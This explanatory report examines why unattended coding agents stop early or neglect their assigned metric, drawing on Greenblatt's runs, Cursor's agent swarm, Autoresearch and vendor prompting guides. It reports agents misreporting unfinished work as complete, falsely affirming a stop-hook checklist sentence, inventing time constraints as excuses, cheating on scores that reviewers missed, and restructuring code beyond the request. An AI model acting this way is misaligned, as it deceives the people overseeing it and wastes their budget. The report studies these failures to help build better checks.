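# Why long-running coding agents stop too early and lose sight of the metric they were given

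## How a long coding run ends, and what counts as stopping too soon

A coding agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it read and edit the files in a codebase, run commands and see the results. Developers call this software the scaffold or the harness. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI are well-known coding agents. People now leave such agents alone for hours or days, often with an instruction to improve one number, called the metric, such as a program's running time, the share of tests it passes or a benchmark score. Some users report that the agent ends the run before it has tried any serious improvement and needs reminding which metric comes first, as in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). Judging such reports requires knowing what ends a run, because in the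 simplest scaffolds nothing checks the work at that moment.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make it act, the scaffold sends it a prompt with the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools, such as a command line or a file editor. The model may answer with a tool call, a structured request to run a command or change a file. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. In OpenAI's Codex, this cycle ends when the model produces an ordinary message with no tool call, and control returns to the user (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

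In an example Anthropic gives developers, a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first turn, the model runs the test suite, and three tests fail. In the second, it reads the source and test files. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which all pass. In the fourth, it reports that it has fixed the bug, and the loop ends because that turn contains no tool call.

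So the form of the output ends the run, whatever its content. Bolin points out that the closing message may be just a question to the user. It may also be a progress report, though developers warn against ending a run this way. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records an extreme case, in which an agent built on the model Qwen3.7-Max was given a multi-stage research task. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had sketched a hypothesis but run no experiments. It then wrote "Ready for your next instruction", and the run ended with a score of zero.

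The context window also limits long runs. It is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that the model can take into account at once, and Bolin notes that it covers both the prompt and the reply. The prompt keeps growing because on every pass through the loop the model receives the whole conversation so far, including each file it has read and each command's output. When a run approaches the limit, the scaffold usually replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction, and carries on.

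Compaction loses some of the conversation, and Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may not survive it. The company advises developers to keep lasting rules in a separate file, which Claude Code inserts again with every request. If a user wrote "running time comes first" only in the opening prompt, the rule may last only as long as the summaries happen to include it. The alternative is a fresh-context restart, in which the scaffold closes the session and starts a new one on the same files with a short handover note. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, tended to wrap up its work as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Anthropic found that compaction did not correct this well enough but restarts did.

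### Who can end a run

By default, the model determines when a coding run ends. GitHub's *The agent loop* calls the Copilot scaffold "purely mechanical": it runs whatever tools the model calls and stops when the model calls none. GitHub therefore provides two signals. One fires every time the loop ends, and the other fires only if the model has explicitly marked the task complete, which it may never do in an ordinary chat session.

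A run can also end when it uses up a budget of turns, time, money or tokens. Anthropic lets developers cap turns and spending, and a cap stops the agent however much work is left. In the worked case above, a limit of two turns would have stopped the agent before it edited anything. Anthropic says that without a cap, the loop suits well-scoped tasks but "can run long" on a prompt such as "improve this codebase". Redwood Research's complaint is the opposite, but both can be true because the loop itself doesn't guarantee a run of any particular length.

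Some scaffolds use a completion check, a condition that must be met before the run can end. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers evaluators a scaffold with an optional "submit" tool. When the tool is enabled, a model that stops calling tools without submitting gets a message urging it to continue. Otherwise, the run ends when the model stops calling tools. The default message, given in UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, asks the model to proceed on its best judgement, or to submit if it believes the task is complete. Copilot's unattended mode works similarly, but its message is sterner and tells the model to stop planning and start implementing if it was planning. A person watching the run can also send such messages, known as nudges.

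These checks rely on the model to affirm that it has finished. Claude Code's /goal command is stricter. The user states a condition, and after each turn a second model judges whether the agent has met it, has not yet met it, or never can. According to Anthropic, this second model sees only the conversation and cannot run commands or open files, so the agent's own output must be able to show that the condition is met. *Loop engineering* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of raising a web page's score on Lighthouse, an automated quality test, to 90 or above and stopping after five tries. With such a criterion, the working model no longer has to decide what is "good enough".

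Finally, a person can interrupt the run at any time. Anyone reading a run's record therefore needs to know which of these mechanisms ended it. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of stopping decisions, flags the runs that the scaffold cut off so that readers don't mistake them for runs the agent chose to end.

### Three tests for an early stop

Suppose a user gives an agent 24 hours to cut the running time of a program that takes 100 seconds. The agent works for 50 minutes and spends 25 of them writing documentation. It gets the program down to 93 seconds and ends the run with a message that the code is now faster and better documented.

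Most users would call that stopping too soon. For the label "early stop" to be justified, three things have to be true:

- **Unmet instructions.** The result does not yet satisfy what the user asked for.
- **Unspent budget.** Time, tokens, money or trials remain.
- **Worthwhile gains.** Further work would have improved the result by more than it cost.

The user in the example asked for a lower time but set no target, so reaching 93 seconds does not complete the task, and neither would reaching 60. If the user had asked for anything under 95 seconds, the agent would have been right to stop. The budget is no reason to stop either, since 23 hours and 10 minutes remain, more than 96 per cent of the allowance.

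*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which formally defines agent failures, in effect applies only the first test, under which a run ends prematurely if its last output fails the end conditions in the instructions. This works well when the instructions contain end conditions, but in the invented example it would count every possible stop as premature, even one at the 24th hour. Also checking for unspent budget helps only a little, because the budget is a maximum and the user presumably does not want 23 hours of computing for an improvement of a tenth of a second. The judgment therefore depends mainly on whether worthwhile gains remained.

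That condition can be written as an inequality. Let V(b) be the value of the result to the user after an additional amount of work b, C(b) the cost of that work, and B the remaining budget. The agent stopped too early if, for some b no larger than B, the expected value of V(b) minus V(0) exceeds C(b). *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), a study of agents that write game-playing programs, cites two classic rules for similar problems. Under Charnov's rule (1976), a foraging animal should leave a patch of food when its rate of return there has fallen to the average elsewhere. Weitzman's rule (1979) covers when to end a search among uncertain options. Both rules assume some knowledge of what continued effort will probably yield.

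The record of a finished run cannot show whether the agent stopped too early, because it covers only what the agent tried and what each attempt gained. The agent's closing statement does not settle the question either, since "no further gains are possible" is an untested prediction. One can find out by continuing the run, with a nudge or a fresh-context restart on the same files, or by comparing it with longer runs on the same task. In the example, suppose that someone restarts the agent five times from the 93-second version. If most of the restarts reach 60 seconds within two hours, the original stop was early. If all five continue for a day and none gets below 92 seconds, it was not early, however odd it looked to quit after 50 minutes. One lucky continuation would prove little, because two runs of the same agent from the same files can differ a good deal.

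Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in *Agent in a Bottle*. They gave agents millions of unlabelled items, such as product listings, and asked for an answer on every one within ten hours and 5 million tokens. That was far too few tokens to put each item to the model separately, so the agents had to train a small model or write a program to do the work. The scaffold cut off 21 of the 60 runs when they hit the token limit, and Sonthalia and colleagues repeated those 21 with the cut-off disabled. On detecting machine-written text, Claude Opus 5 rose from 0.713 to 0.929 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On judging search results, GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 0.074 and still reached about half the score that the same model gets when it answers item by item. Knowing that both had run out of tokens would not have been enough to tell these two cases apart. These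 runs are not early stops, because the scaffold ended them, but the same method applies to runs that agents choose to end.

A rule for ending runs can make two kinds of mistake. *BAGEN* (2026), a paper on whether agents can manage a budget, calls them the false abort, which ends a run that would have succeeded, and the false continue, which prolongs a run that fails anyway. A scaffold that never lets the agent stop has no false aborts but more false continues.

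### Late stops and metric neglect

A late stop is the opposite error, in which the agent keeps working after the result is correct or when further work is no longer worthwhile. Late stops are common. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that in solved bug-fixing runs, a median of 35 to 60 per cent of the steps came after the first correct fix, and that later edits sometimes broke the fix. The agent in the invented example would have stopped late if 93 seconds had been the lowest time it could practically reach and it had spent another 20 hours on variants.

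Metric neglect means that the agent spends its budget on things other than the metric that the instructions put first, and it can occur in a run of any length. The 25 minutes of documentation are a clear example, unless the user also asked for documentation. If the agent had spent those minutes using a profiler, which measures where a program loses time, the running time would not have changed either, but the work would have been aimed at reducing it. An agent can also neglect the metric for all 24 hours, and a completion check that only keeps it running would then lead to more documentation.

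### Failures that look alike

**Running out of budget** can leave the same half-finished result as an early stop. Of the 21 runs that the scaffold cut off in the experiment by Sonthalia and colleagues, eight had not delivered the required file of answers. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should watch the budget, then launched a script that labelled thousands of samples through separate model calls and soon used up the remaining budget. A nudge to continue would not have helped that run. The agent in the invented example had nearly its whole budget left, so it did not stop for this reason.

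**Lack of skill** is harder to separate from stopping early. The other 39 runs ended voluntarily, some of them with poor results. Claude Sonnet 5 twice handed the whole job of extracting product attributes to a small off-the-shelf model without training it for the task, and scored far below what it achieves when it answers directly. One of those runs used 4.68 million tokens and the other 1 million, so the low scores came from that decision rather than from unspent budget. Another run combined both failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file, received the first 49 lines with a warning that there was more, concluded that the file had only 49 items, answered those and declared the task complete with about 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left. It stopped early because it misread the file, and an instruction to work longer might only have made it treat the same 49 items more carefully.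 For the invented agent, the sign of a lack of skill would be that repeated restarts achieve nothing while a competent engineer reaches 40 seconds in an afternoon.

**Gaming the score** means raising the number without making the improvement it is meant to measure. If the invented agent had stored the answer to the benchmark's one test input and simply printed it, the measured time might have dropped to a fraction of a second, but the program would be no faster on any other input. This is nearly the opposite of metric neglect, because the agent pays too much attention to the metric. Breaking the rules does not always help, though. Huang and Xiao found that agents had read one game's source code in 30 of 292 trials, despite instructions discouraging it, and those sessions had no statistical advantage in the final test.

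### Open-ended and pass/fail tasks

Fixing a reported bug is a pass/fail task, which is complete once a fixed set of checks passes. Making a program faster is open-ended, because the score can always go a little higher.

A pass/fail task has a definite point at which the work is done, and the agent has to recognise it. Researchers can find that point afterwards by running the checks on every intermediate version, and count how many steps late the agent stopped. The agent usually cannot see the final checks and has to rely on its own tests, so some extra verification is reasonable. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) asked agents, when a test of their own first passed, whether they would submit now. They agreed in only 6 to 7 per cent of 439 cases. In 61 to 72 per cent of the cases where they carried on, the fix already passed the hidden tests, so the further work was unnecessary. In the rest,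 the fix was not yet right and the agent had good reason not to submit. A crude rule in the scaffold can work fairly well. In one setup, a rule that only counted passing tests cut costs by more than half, at a loss of 2.8 points.

Open-ended work has no such event to count. The instructions are never fully met, so the decision to stop depends on a forecast of what another hour of work would achieve, and neither the agent nor a reviewer can get that forecast from the files. These tasks are attractive for long runs because their results are easy to check, but this also makes the decision harder. Redwood Research notes that when results are easy to check, an agent can build its own tests and keep improving its solution against them for a very long time, recovering from its mistakes along the way. An hour with little progress may therefore mean that no gains remain, or that the agent has kept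 adjusting one approach and has not tried the next.

A user can turn an open-ended task into one with an end that a completion check can verify by naming a threshold, such as the Lighthouse score of 90. But someone has to choose that threshold, usually before anyone knows what is achievable. In the invented example, an agent asked for 90 seconds may correctly stop at 89.9, even if 40 was within reach. If the user asks for 10 seconds instead, they may pay for 24 hours of work towards an impossible target.

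## First-hand reports from people running agents on large projects

The complaint that agents quit before making any serious improvement comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. In April 2026 he published two accounts of running agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic models that newer ones have since replaced. One is mainly about what the agents achieved on very large software projects, and the other is mainly about work they skipped without saying so. For much of this he used his own scaffold, in which a planning agent hands tasks to worker agents and no person needs to be present.

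### Months of useful work, with reminders

Greenblatt picked two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years and whose results are easy to check. He spent one to two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, which metrics to use and what infrastructure to build on. He estimates that the agents then did 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, they beat or nearly beat a large closed-source program in some respects but fell short in others, and they left bugs and missing features. In the other, he expected the result to be impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source project of its kind. The code was poor, though he has since found methods that he thinks would have made most of it acceptable.

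The agents fairly often set poor priorities, and they tended to consider themselves done before they had tried the harder kinds of improvement. Greenblatt had to remind them which metric came first, nudge them to keep going, and occasionally ask them to clean up their code, even though the clean-up was already in their written instructions.

Some of the stops were probably too early, since the projects produced months of useful work with the help of these nudges. Greenblatt does not report how often he nudged the agents or how much they gained afterwards, so the stops could have meant losing hours or months of work.

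Greenblatt explains why the bad decisions were not catastrophic. The agents kept revising the programs against tests and benchmarks, so a later pass could repair a poor choice. The tests may also be wrong, but several agents can write them independently or improve them as the project goes on. He expects this approach to work less well on software that is hard to build in small steps, such as distributed systems or programs that depend on difficult algorithms. The approach also makes early stops more harmful than they look, because an agent that quits misses the later passes that would have corrected its mistakes.

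A third project went less well. Greenblatt asked the agents to improve something in AI research and development that people had already optimised heavily. He tentatively estimates that their progress was equivalent to between a few days and a little over a week of a strong professional's work. The agents were weak at finding good ideas, choosing which to investigate and deciding how much time to spend on each, and they spent long periods waiting for experiments to finish. Most of their effort went into tweaks that brought small gains. They kept to the metric, so reminding them of it would have changed little, and a completion check would only have led to more tweaks. It is also unclear how much a better agent could have improved on such a well-optimised starting point.

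Greenblatt expects large gains if a person spends 15 minutes giving the agents tips every day or so, because many of their mistakes are obvious even to someone who hardly knows the project. He has not measured this, and he says the agents are not very good at using advice.

### A refactoring that left the old code running

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt discusses tasks that are harder to check. In his most detailed example, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a Python codebase to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other things while it waits for a slow operation. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The agent first wrote a plan that listed the changes and included testing them.

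The agent then wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program kept calling the old ones. It added none of the interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests all passed because they exercised code the agent had not touched. In its closing report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility.

Greenblatt did a quick check and found that things did not work. He asked the agent how the new code worked, and its answer did not mention the missing parts. It said it had not carried out the refactor only when he asked whether it had. He then told it explicitly to remove the old versions and make everything asynchronous. It did part of that and again did not mention what was missing. He suspects that one obstacle was the test suite, which still called the old functions. He had to ask the agent several more times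 to check whether it had completed everything.

A completion check that ran only the existing tests would have accepted the first version. Asking the agent directly whether it had completed the full instructions worked better. Greenblatt says agents usually answer this question at once that they have not. The model therefore had the information it needed to see the gap, even though its closing report did not include it.

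The same thing happened on a small research project that used Claude Code's standard scaffold. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" and investigate some further questions. The reversal curse is the finding that a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". He told the agent that it was working autonomously and should be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts without saying so, usually the harder ones, where a program could not easily check the result.

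With the standard scaffold, the agents mostly gave no reason for skipping something. In his autonomous runs, the worker agent gave reasons when a reviewer agent pointed out a gap. It would reply that the missing part was "future work", that the write-up already documented it as a limitation, or that time was short, although there was no time limit. These replies often satisfied the reviewers. The agents responded much better to a human user, even one who only hinted that something should perhaps be done. So an automatic message may not work as well as a person's nudge, even when it contains the same criticism.

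### What he tried, and what got past it

Greenblatt first tried to counter early stopping by making a skill, which is a file of reusable guidance that Claude Code can load for a particular kind of task. In it, he told the agent in strong terms to work thoroughly and to overcome its bias towards stopping early. The model often stopped early despite this instruction.

Greenblatt next added an exit checklist that required the agent to review whether it had followed the instructions. This helped somewhat, but the agent would often do part of the list, fix some of the problems it found and skim the remaining steps. Greenblatt then required the agent to restart the list and complete all of it, which it did only after repetitive, rather aggressive prompting. Agents also wrote down problems instead of fixing them, and insisting on fixes reduced this but didn't stop it.

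Greenblatt then required the agent to launch a reviewer agent to compare the work with the instructions. This caught more omissions, but it also produced the replies about time constraints. When questioned, the model agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to exit. Greenblatt gives this answer little weight because he doubts that Opus 4.5 can observe its own reasoning well enough for its answer to be more informative than another model's reading of the transcript.

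Without a completion check, the agents did not follow the checklist properly. Greenblatt added one with a stop hook, a piece of the scaffold that runs whenever the agent tries to finish. The hook prompted the agent to go through the checklist and let the run end only after the agent output a set sentence declaring that it had thoroughly completed the task and every item on the list. The hook could check for the sentence but could not verify the work, and the agent sometimes output the sentence when it was plainly untrue.

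Greenblatt also tentatively believes that prompts should contain no hint of hurry, because the agent may later cite it as a reason to finish. A stated budget had the same effect, so he suggests setting it higher than one would otherwise want. The drawback is that a run that goes wrong can then cost more.

Finally, he put a planning agent outside the worker's loop. It splits the project into smaller tasks, reviews each worker's output, and issues a new task for anything missing. A worker can still stop early, but that no longer ends the project. In some cases he also had several agents attempt the same task in parallel and a reviewer choose the best version. The differences between versions helped show whether more work was worthwhile. Both methods require more model calls per task, and the planner still has to judge the workers' output correctly.

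Greenblatt found it harder to get the checklist right with Opus 4.6. With a very thorough checklist, the newer model spent so much time on unproductive checking that he thinks the list reduced its performance overall. With a lighter one, it often skipped parts of the task for no good reason and only partly disclosed this. He knows of no prompt that reliably produces something in between, so he uses a shorter checklist and puts separate checks in the scaffold. Often another agent reviews what happened, and a new worker then continues with a fresh context. Because a rule written to correct one model's early stops caused wasted work in the next, such a rule is worth retesting when the model changes.

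Greenblatt says the final set-up mostly mitigates the problem but makes runs slower and causes various kinds of bloat. In an appendix, he estimates that in the cases where the problem is worst, measures he tailored to the specific issue resolved one aspect of the problem by about 80 per cent and a related aspect by about 50 per cent. He does not name the two aspects there or describe a measurement, so the numbers are best read as his impression. He also says that the measures depended on human judgement and that a general-purpose version would have worked less well.

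### What the reviewer agents missed

A reviewer is a separate instance of the model that hasn't done the work, so it may not share the worker's view of it. Greenblatt found that in relatively straightforward cases, a reviewer gives a reasonable picture of the work as long as its prompt asks for criticism and tells it not to trust existing write-ups. Several things went wrong in his harder runs.

A worker that launches its own reviewer also writes the reviewer's instructions, and these sometimes called for a much less serious check than Greenblatt wanted. Reviewers also accepted write-ups that claimed more than the work supported. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the kind of cheating the worker had committed. Reviewers without such a warning missed cheating much more often.

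In one case, Greenblatt had several runs working in parallel to raise a score, and he asked a model to merge their approaches and describe how they differed. One approach's score looked much better because it was blatantly cheating. The merging model did not flag this clearly, so Greenblatt lost time having it combine and tune the approaches. When he asked about cheating, the model immediately said there was some. A close reading of its summary would also have revealed it.

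As a result, a reviewer's rating can be a poor guide to progress, because a run that cheats and overstates its results accomplishes less but looks better. Greenblatt also noticed that reviewers were somewhat worse at judging a project when the scaffold had been running periodic reviews and choosing its next tasks from them. He tentatively suggests that the work had come to suit reviewers in general. If that is right, a scaffold that uses the same kind of reviewer both to steer a run and to decide when it is finished will tend to accept unfinished work.

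### How far one person's account reaches

Greenblatt warns that his way of working makes these failures more common and easier to see. He often gives agents work that is very difficult or hard to check, and often leaves them to run unsupervised for a long time. He expects much less trouble for someone who works closely with an agent on ordinary programming. Other people have told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less but is less competent on loosely specified tasks. He did not test this himself.

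He has also chosen not to identify the two large software projects, so nobody else can rerun them or check the estimate of 3 to 12 months. He ran his large tasks several times with different prompts and scaffold settings and found the results "surprisingly invariant", but he gives no counts. His comparison of the two models is also loose. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5, but his own work changed at about the time he switched, and he attributes most of the improvement to the newer model's larger context window.

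The refactoring shows that a test suite can pass even when the program never uses the change, and the stop hook shows that an agent can affirm a condition it has not met. Greenblatt's reports don't establish how often either happens or how much each countermeasure contributed. He added the measures one after another while fixing loopholes in the earlier ones, and he did not run the same tasks with and without each of them. His reports also cannot separate a habit of these two models from an effect of his own scaffold and prompts, though accounts from people using other scaffolds help with that.

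### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, ran a project on a similar scale. In January 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that a swarm of agents had built a web browser that "kind of works" after running for a week without human intervention. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the post drew more than 6 million views. Wilson Lin, who ran the project, writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents produced over a million lines of code in close to a week.

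Before the week without intervention, Lin made many attempts that did need it, which he describes in a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*. He first asked Opus 4.5 to plan a browser engine in detail, then repeatedly nudged it to "keep going". The model lost track of what it was doing, got stuck on complex details, and often stopped to claim success when it was far from achieving it. Lin then had the agent divide the project into pieces, started agents on them by hand, and nudged them when they stopped. This got more done, but the results were not much better.

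This closely matches Greenblatt's experience with the same model, although the project, scaffold and observer were different. Lin also found that, in his runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was much better at staying focused and completing things than Opus 4.5, which tended to stop earlier and take shortcuts. He gives no figures and was redesigning the scaffold during the same period, so this is weaker evidence than a test of both models in one fixed set-up.

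When Lin first ran many agents together, he gave them equal status and let them choose their own tasks through a shared file. They avoided the difficult parts, made small, safe changes, and worked for long periods without making progress. The agents in Greenblatt's AI research task had done something similar with their tweaks, and stopping was not the problem in either case.

Lin then separated the roles. A planner laid out the work, an executor took responsibility for it, and workers carried out single tasks. At the end of each cycle a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. This solved most of the coordination problems, but it was rigid, and the slowest worker held up everyone else. So he merged the planner with the executor. He also removed the judge because the agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to completion.

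The merged agent then began to sleep at random, refuse to plan more than a few narrow tasks, and claim the project was finished when it wasn't. Lin blames the number of jobs the agent had, which now included deciding whether the project was finished. That is plausible, but he had removed the independent judge in the same redesign, so either change could have brought the false claims back.

In the final design, a planner that writes no code hands out tasks and can create sub-planners for parts of the project. Each worker sends back a report of what it did, including any concerns and deviations from the task. The planner receives these reports even after it considers itself done, and can respond by planning more work. The reports act as automatic nudges that also contain new information about the state of the project.

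The agents also had trouble with priorities. The first instructions were to implement the specifications for web browsers and fix bugs, and the agents went deep into obscure, rarely used features. Lin had also assumed that the agents would keep the browser reasonably fast, but they did so only after he added explicit instructions and enforced time limits on the program. This failure is milder than the metric neglect in Greenblatt's projects, because nobody had told the agents that speed mattered. Part of Lin's remedy was to reword the instructions. He found that "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than a reminder to finish, and that asking for "20-100 tasks" led to far more ambitious plans than asking for many tasks.

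Agents can also make large gains on a metric. Lin reports that one long-running agent made Cursor's video rendering 25 times faster by rewriting it in the programming language Rust, and that Cursor merged the code. Cursor chose to describe this success, and Lin does not say how many comparable attempts failed. At the time of that post, agents still sometimes ran for far too long, and the system needed regular fresh starts. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Cursor has kept the division of labour between planners and workers in a later, much faster swarm, and attributes the swarm's advantage more to splitting context between them than to parallel work.

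### Users whose agents would not stop

Cursor opened a version of this scaffold to more of its customers in February 2026. *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) gives the familiar diagnosis that leading models forget the big picture, lose track of what they are doing or "stop at partial completion". To counter this, Cursor has the user approve a plan before work starts and has several agents check each other's work. Cursor reports that these agents produced much larger code changes than its other agents, and that users merged those changes at a comparable rate.

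Several customers then described the opposite problem in Cursor's discussion thread *Share your experience with Long-running Agents*. One had asked for link previews, a small feature. The agent built a skeleton in 3 commits and spent the next 96 on edge cases in URL parsing. It repeatedly wrote a test, found another edge case and fixed it. After three hours the feature still did not fully work, and the user stopped the run.

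Another customer gave an agent based on OpenAI's Codex 5.3 a plan for recognising workouts in an exercise app. The agent worked productively for seven hours, then spent more than 30 hours restructuring the codebase, which neither the request nor the approved plan called for. The customer kept only the early work. A third customer stopped a conversion of style files after 30 hours because the agent was needlessly improving its own tools. A fourth watched an agent confirm about 70 times that it had finished the first stage of a plan, without ever starting the second.

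The second of these runs shows how much the outcome can depend on the person monitoring the agent. The user saw from the commits that a restructuring had begun and let it continue, hoping it would help. The user later gave the agent a smaller task with a three-hour limit. The result was satisfactory, although another company's agent did about equally well in less time.

People who post in such a thread are not a random sample of users, and some were pleased. One called the agent's ability to keep working a huge improvement. Still, the complaints show that a scaffold can keep an agent from stopping early without fixing its poor choice of work. The agent with the link previews had hours to finish the feature but used nearly all of its commits on something else.

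### A loop with orders never to stop

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released Autoresearch, a small project in which the agent is not allowed to stop early. The agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. Fortune (2026) reports that the model and training process take up only 630 lines of Python. The agent may edit one file and has one metric, which measures how well the trained model predicts text. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it reverts the change and tries something else.

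The instruction file includes the words "NEVER STOP". It also tells the agent "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue", as quoted by Verdent, a company that makes coding tools. But an instruction can't keep an agent going if the software around it ends the run. *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026), by the AI chip company Cerebras, reports that Codex's command for unattended use carries out one run and exits, so Cerebras wrote a script that restarts Codex after each experiment. The log of results and the code history carry over between sessions.

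A developer writing for O'Reilly left an autoresearch agent running overnight. It completed 40 experiments, of which it kept 9, discarded 28 and lost 3 to crashes. The model's error fell by 5.9 per cent, and its peak memory use fell from 44 to 17 gigabytes. Experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping, though the agent continued to propose and test ideas as instructed. In the morning the developer found that a linter, a tool that automatically checks and tidies code, had been changing one training setting from 0.5 to 0.3 each time the agent saved the file, and that about four hours of computing had been wasted.

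Nine failures in a row would not alone have justified stopping. By the developer's account, Karpathy's own run made 700 experiments in two days and found 20 genuine improvements, or one in every 35, so a much longer streak of failures would have been normal there. The overnight agent's mistake was to keep trying new ideas without checking why the old rate of success had disappeared. The developer blames the environment and plans to add a check, before each experiment, that the file has not changed.

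Cerebras had more trouble with the metric, though neither model in its first experiment strayed from the task. That trial used Karpathy's set-up, which ran one experiment per session and accepted a change only if it matched or beat the current score. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the faster Codex-Spark, each had six hours from the same starting point. Both found that the main gain came from changing how the training process lowers its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. The loop accepted 67 per cent of GPT-5.4's proposed changes and 17 per cent of Codex-Spark's.

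In the second, looser experiment, Cerebras wanted to run a very large model in a fifth of its normal memory by loading only the parts needed at each moment, and it asked the agents to work out which parts to load and when. Over 19 experiments, the agents shifted to a different question, which was how much of the model they could switch off while keeping at least 95 per cent of its accuracy. They tested this by masking parts that still sat in memory. The masked model performed worse and used just as much memory, which Cerebras had asked them to reduce. The results stayed in the project's files, and Cerebras found that they sent all the later iterations further from the goal. The work was further off course after 12 hours without supervision.

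Cerebras refocused the agents by removing the distracting material, giving each experiment its own directory, validating results more strictly and more often, and redirecting the agents by hand. It concludes that the environment matters more than the choice of model. The comparison does not quite establish that, because the second problem was also much harder and less familiar than the first.

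## What model developers say about unattended runs

Anthropic now warns customers about stops much like those Greenblatt and Lin ran into. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and within days published a prompting guide for developers who build on it. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, gives a detailed description of the part about agents that run unattended.

ITHome begins with a developer who leaves an agent to migrate a codebase overnight. In the morning, the developer finds a last message in which the agent says it has migrated three interfaces and will next handle the two remaining endpoints and add tests. The agent did nothing after sending it, and the developer has to type "continue" to get the rest of the work.

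### Four ways to stop with work left

By ITHome's account, Anthropic lists four kinds of unwanted stop:

- The agent writes a long summary and announces its next step, but makes no tool call to carry it out.
- The agent asks whether it may continue, when nobody is there to answer.
- The agent lists decisions for the user, although by its own account none of them prevents it from doing the remaining work.
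- The agent halts to report because it has finished a small stage or because its turn has already grown long.

All four end the run because the message contains no tool call. The model's interface then returns "end_turn", which means only that the model has finished this turn, but many scaffolds treat it as completion of the task. Anthropic tells developers to treat a turn that ends in text alone as a report, never as proof that the task is done.

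The missing work is at least visible in these messages, unlike in the closing report from Greenblatt's refactoring. In the overnight migration, the last message shows that two endpoints remain, so a one-word prompt is enough to get the agent to continue. The milestone report is harder to catch on open-ended work, which has no list of remaining items, so a report of good progress looks like a normal ending.

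ITHome attributes the early stops to the model's habit of reporting. Anthropic promotes Opus 5.5 as communicating more actively and summarising more clearly, which helps when someone is watching. In an unattended run, though, stopping to ask a question can leave the run idle all night. ITHome concludes that the model was not slacking and that the developer's own program ended the job. That conclusion is fair if the scaffold treats any text as completion.

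But too much reporting can't be the whole cause. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* covers a more expensive model that, by default, writes fewer updates during long stretches of tool use than its predecessor. On complex unattended work, this model too sometimes describes its next step without taking it, or asks permission for a step the request already covered.

The notes that Opus 5.5 writes between tool calls do not end a run, because a tool call follows. But the interface leaves them blank by default, and ITHome warns that this can make a long task look frozen. A user who doesn't know the notes are hidden may interrupt a run that is going well.

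### Prompts against stopping

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommends adding two passages to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. One covers autonomy and begins by stating that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions during the task. The model should take any reversible step that follows from the request, and stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Before ending a turn, it should check its last paragraph and, if that is a plan, a question or a promise, do the work immediately.

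The other passage covers scope and directly addresses the agent that lists decisions and waits. It defines the whole request as the deliverable and tells the model not to scale it down. If a question comes up, the model should first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer. If one part is blocked, it should complete the others and state exactly what it left out.

Anthropic says that the autonomy passage alone keeps most of the effect, and that much of that effect comes from the passage's opening sentence, which describes the user as absent but does not order the model to persist. Some of these stops may therefore happen because the model acts as though a person were there to reply. This would not explain everything Greenblatt saw, since Opus 4.5 skipped the harder parts of his research project even though he had told it that it was working autonomously.

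Anthropic warns that the autonomy passage can also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, and advises developers to test this on their own tasks. In an unattended run, a wrong guess at the start could waste the rest of the run.

OpenAI gives developers a very similar instruction. If the model is about to end its turn with a suggested next step, a plan or a request for a routine decision, it should take those steps itself, if authorised, and flag any assumptions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* includes a sample prompt that tells the model to favour progress over clarification when the request is clear enough to attempt. For coding agents on the same model, OpenAI advises developers to spell out the acceptance criteria and when to continue or ask for help. The behaviour is probably not unique to Claude, since two competing companies both write instructions against ending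 on a plan or a needless question.

An older prompt addresses Claude's tendency to wrap up near the context limit. Anthropic's earlier guide to the Claude 4 models suggested telling the model that the scaffold would compact the conversation automatically, so it had no reason to stop. Anthropic's current *Prompting best practices* includes nearly the same text. This prompt also works by giving the model accurate information about its situation, because a model that hasn't been told about compaction may treat the context limit as the end of the run.

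More forceful instructions do not always help. Anthropic advises developers to remove reminders to verify work when they move to Claude Opus 5, because the model checks its own work well and the reminders make it check too much. Greenblatt had a similar experience when he moved his thorough checklist from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

### Checks that do not depend on the model's word

Anthropic's other remedies for Opus 5.5 are in the scaffold. The developer breaks the job into a task list that the agent checks off as it works. If a turn ends with items still open and the agent has not explained what is blocking it, the scaffold sends a message listing those items. In ITHome's example, the message tells the agent to migrate the two remaining endpoints and update their tests, or to say where it is stuck.

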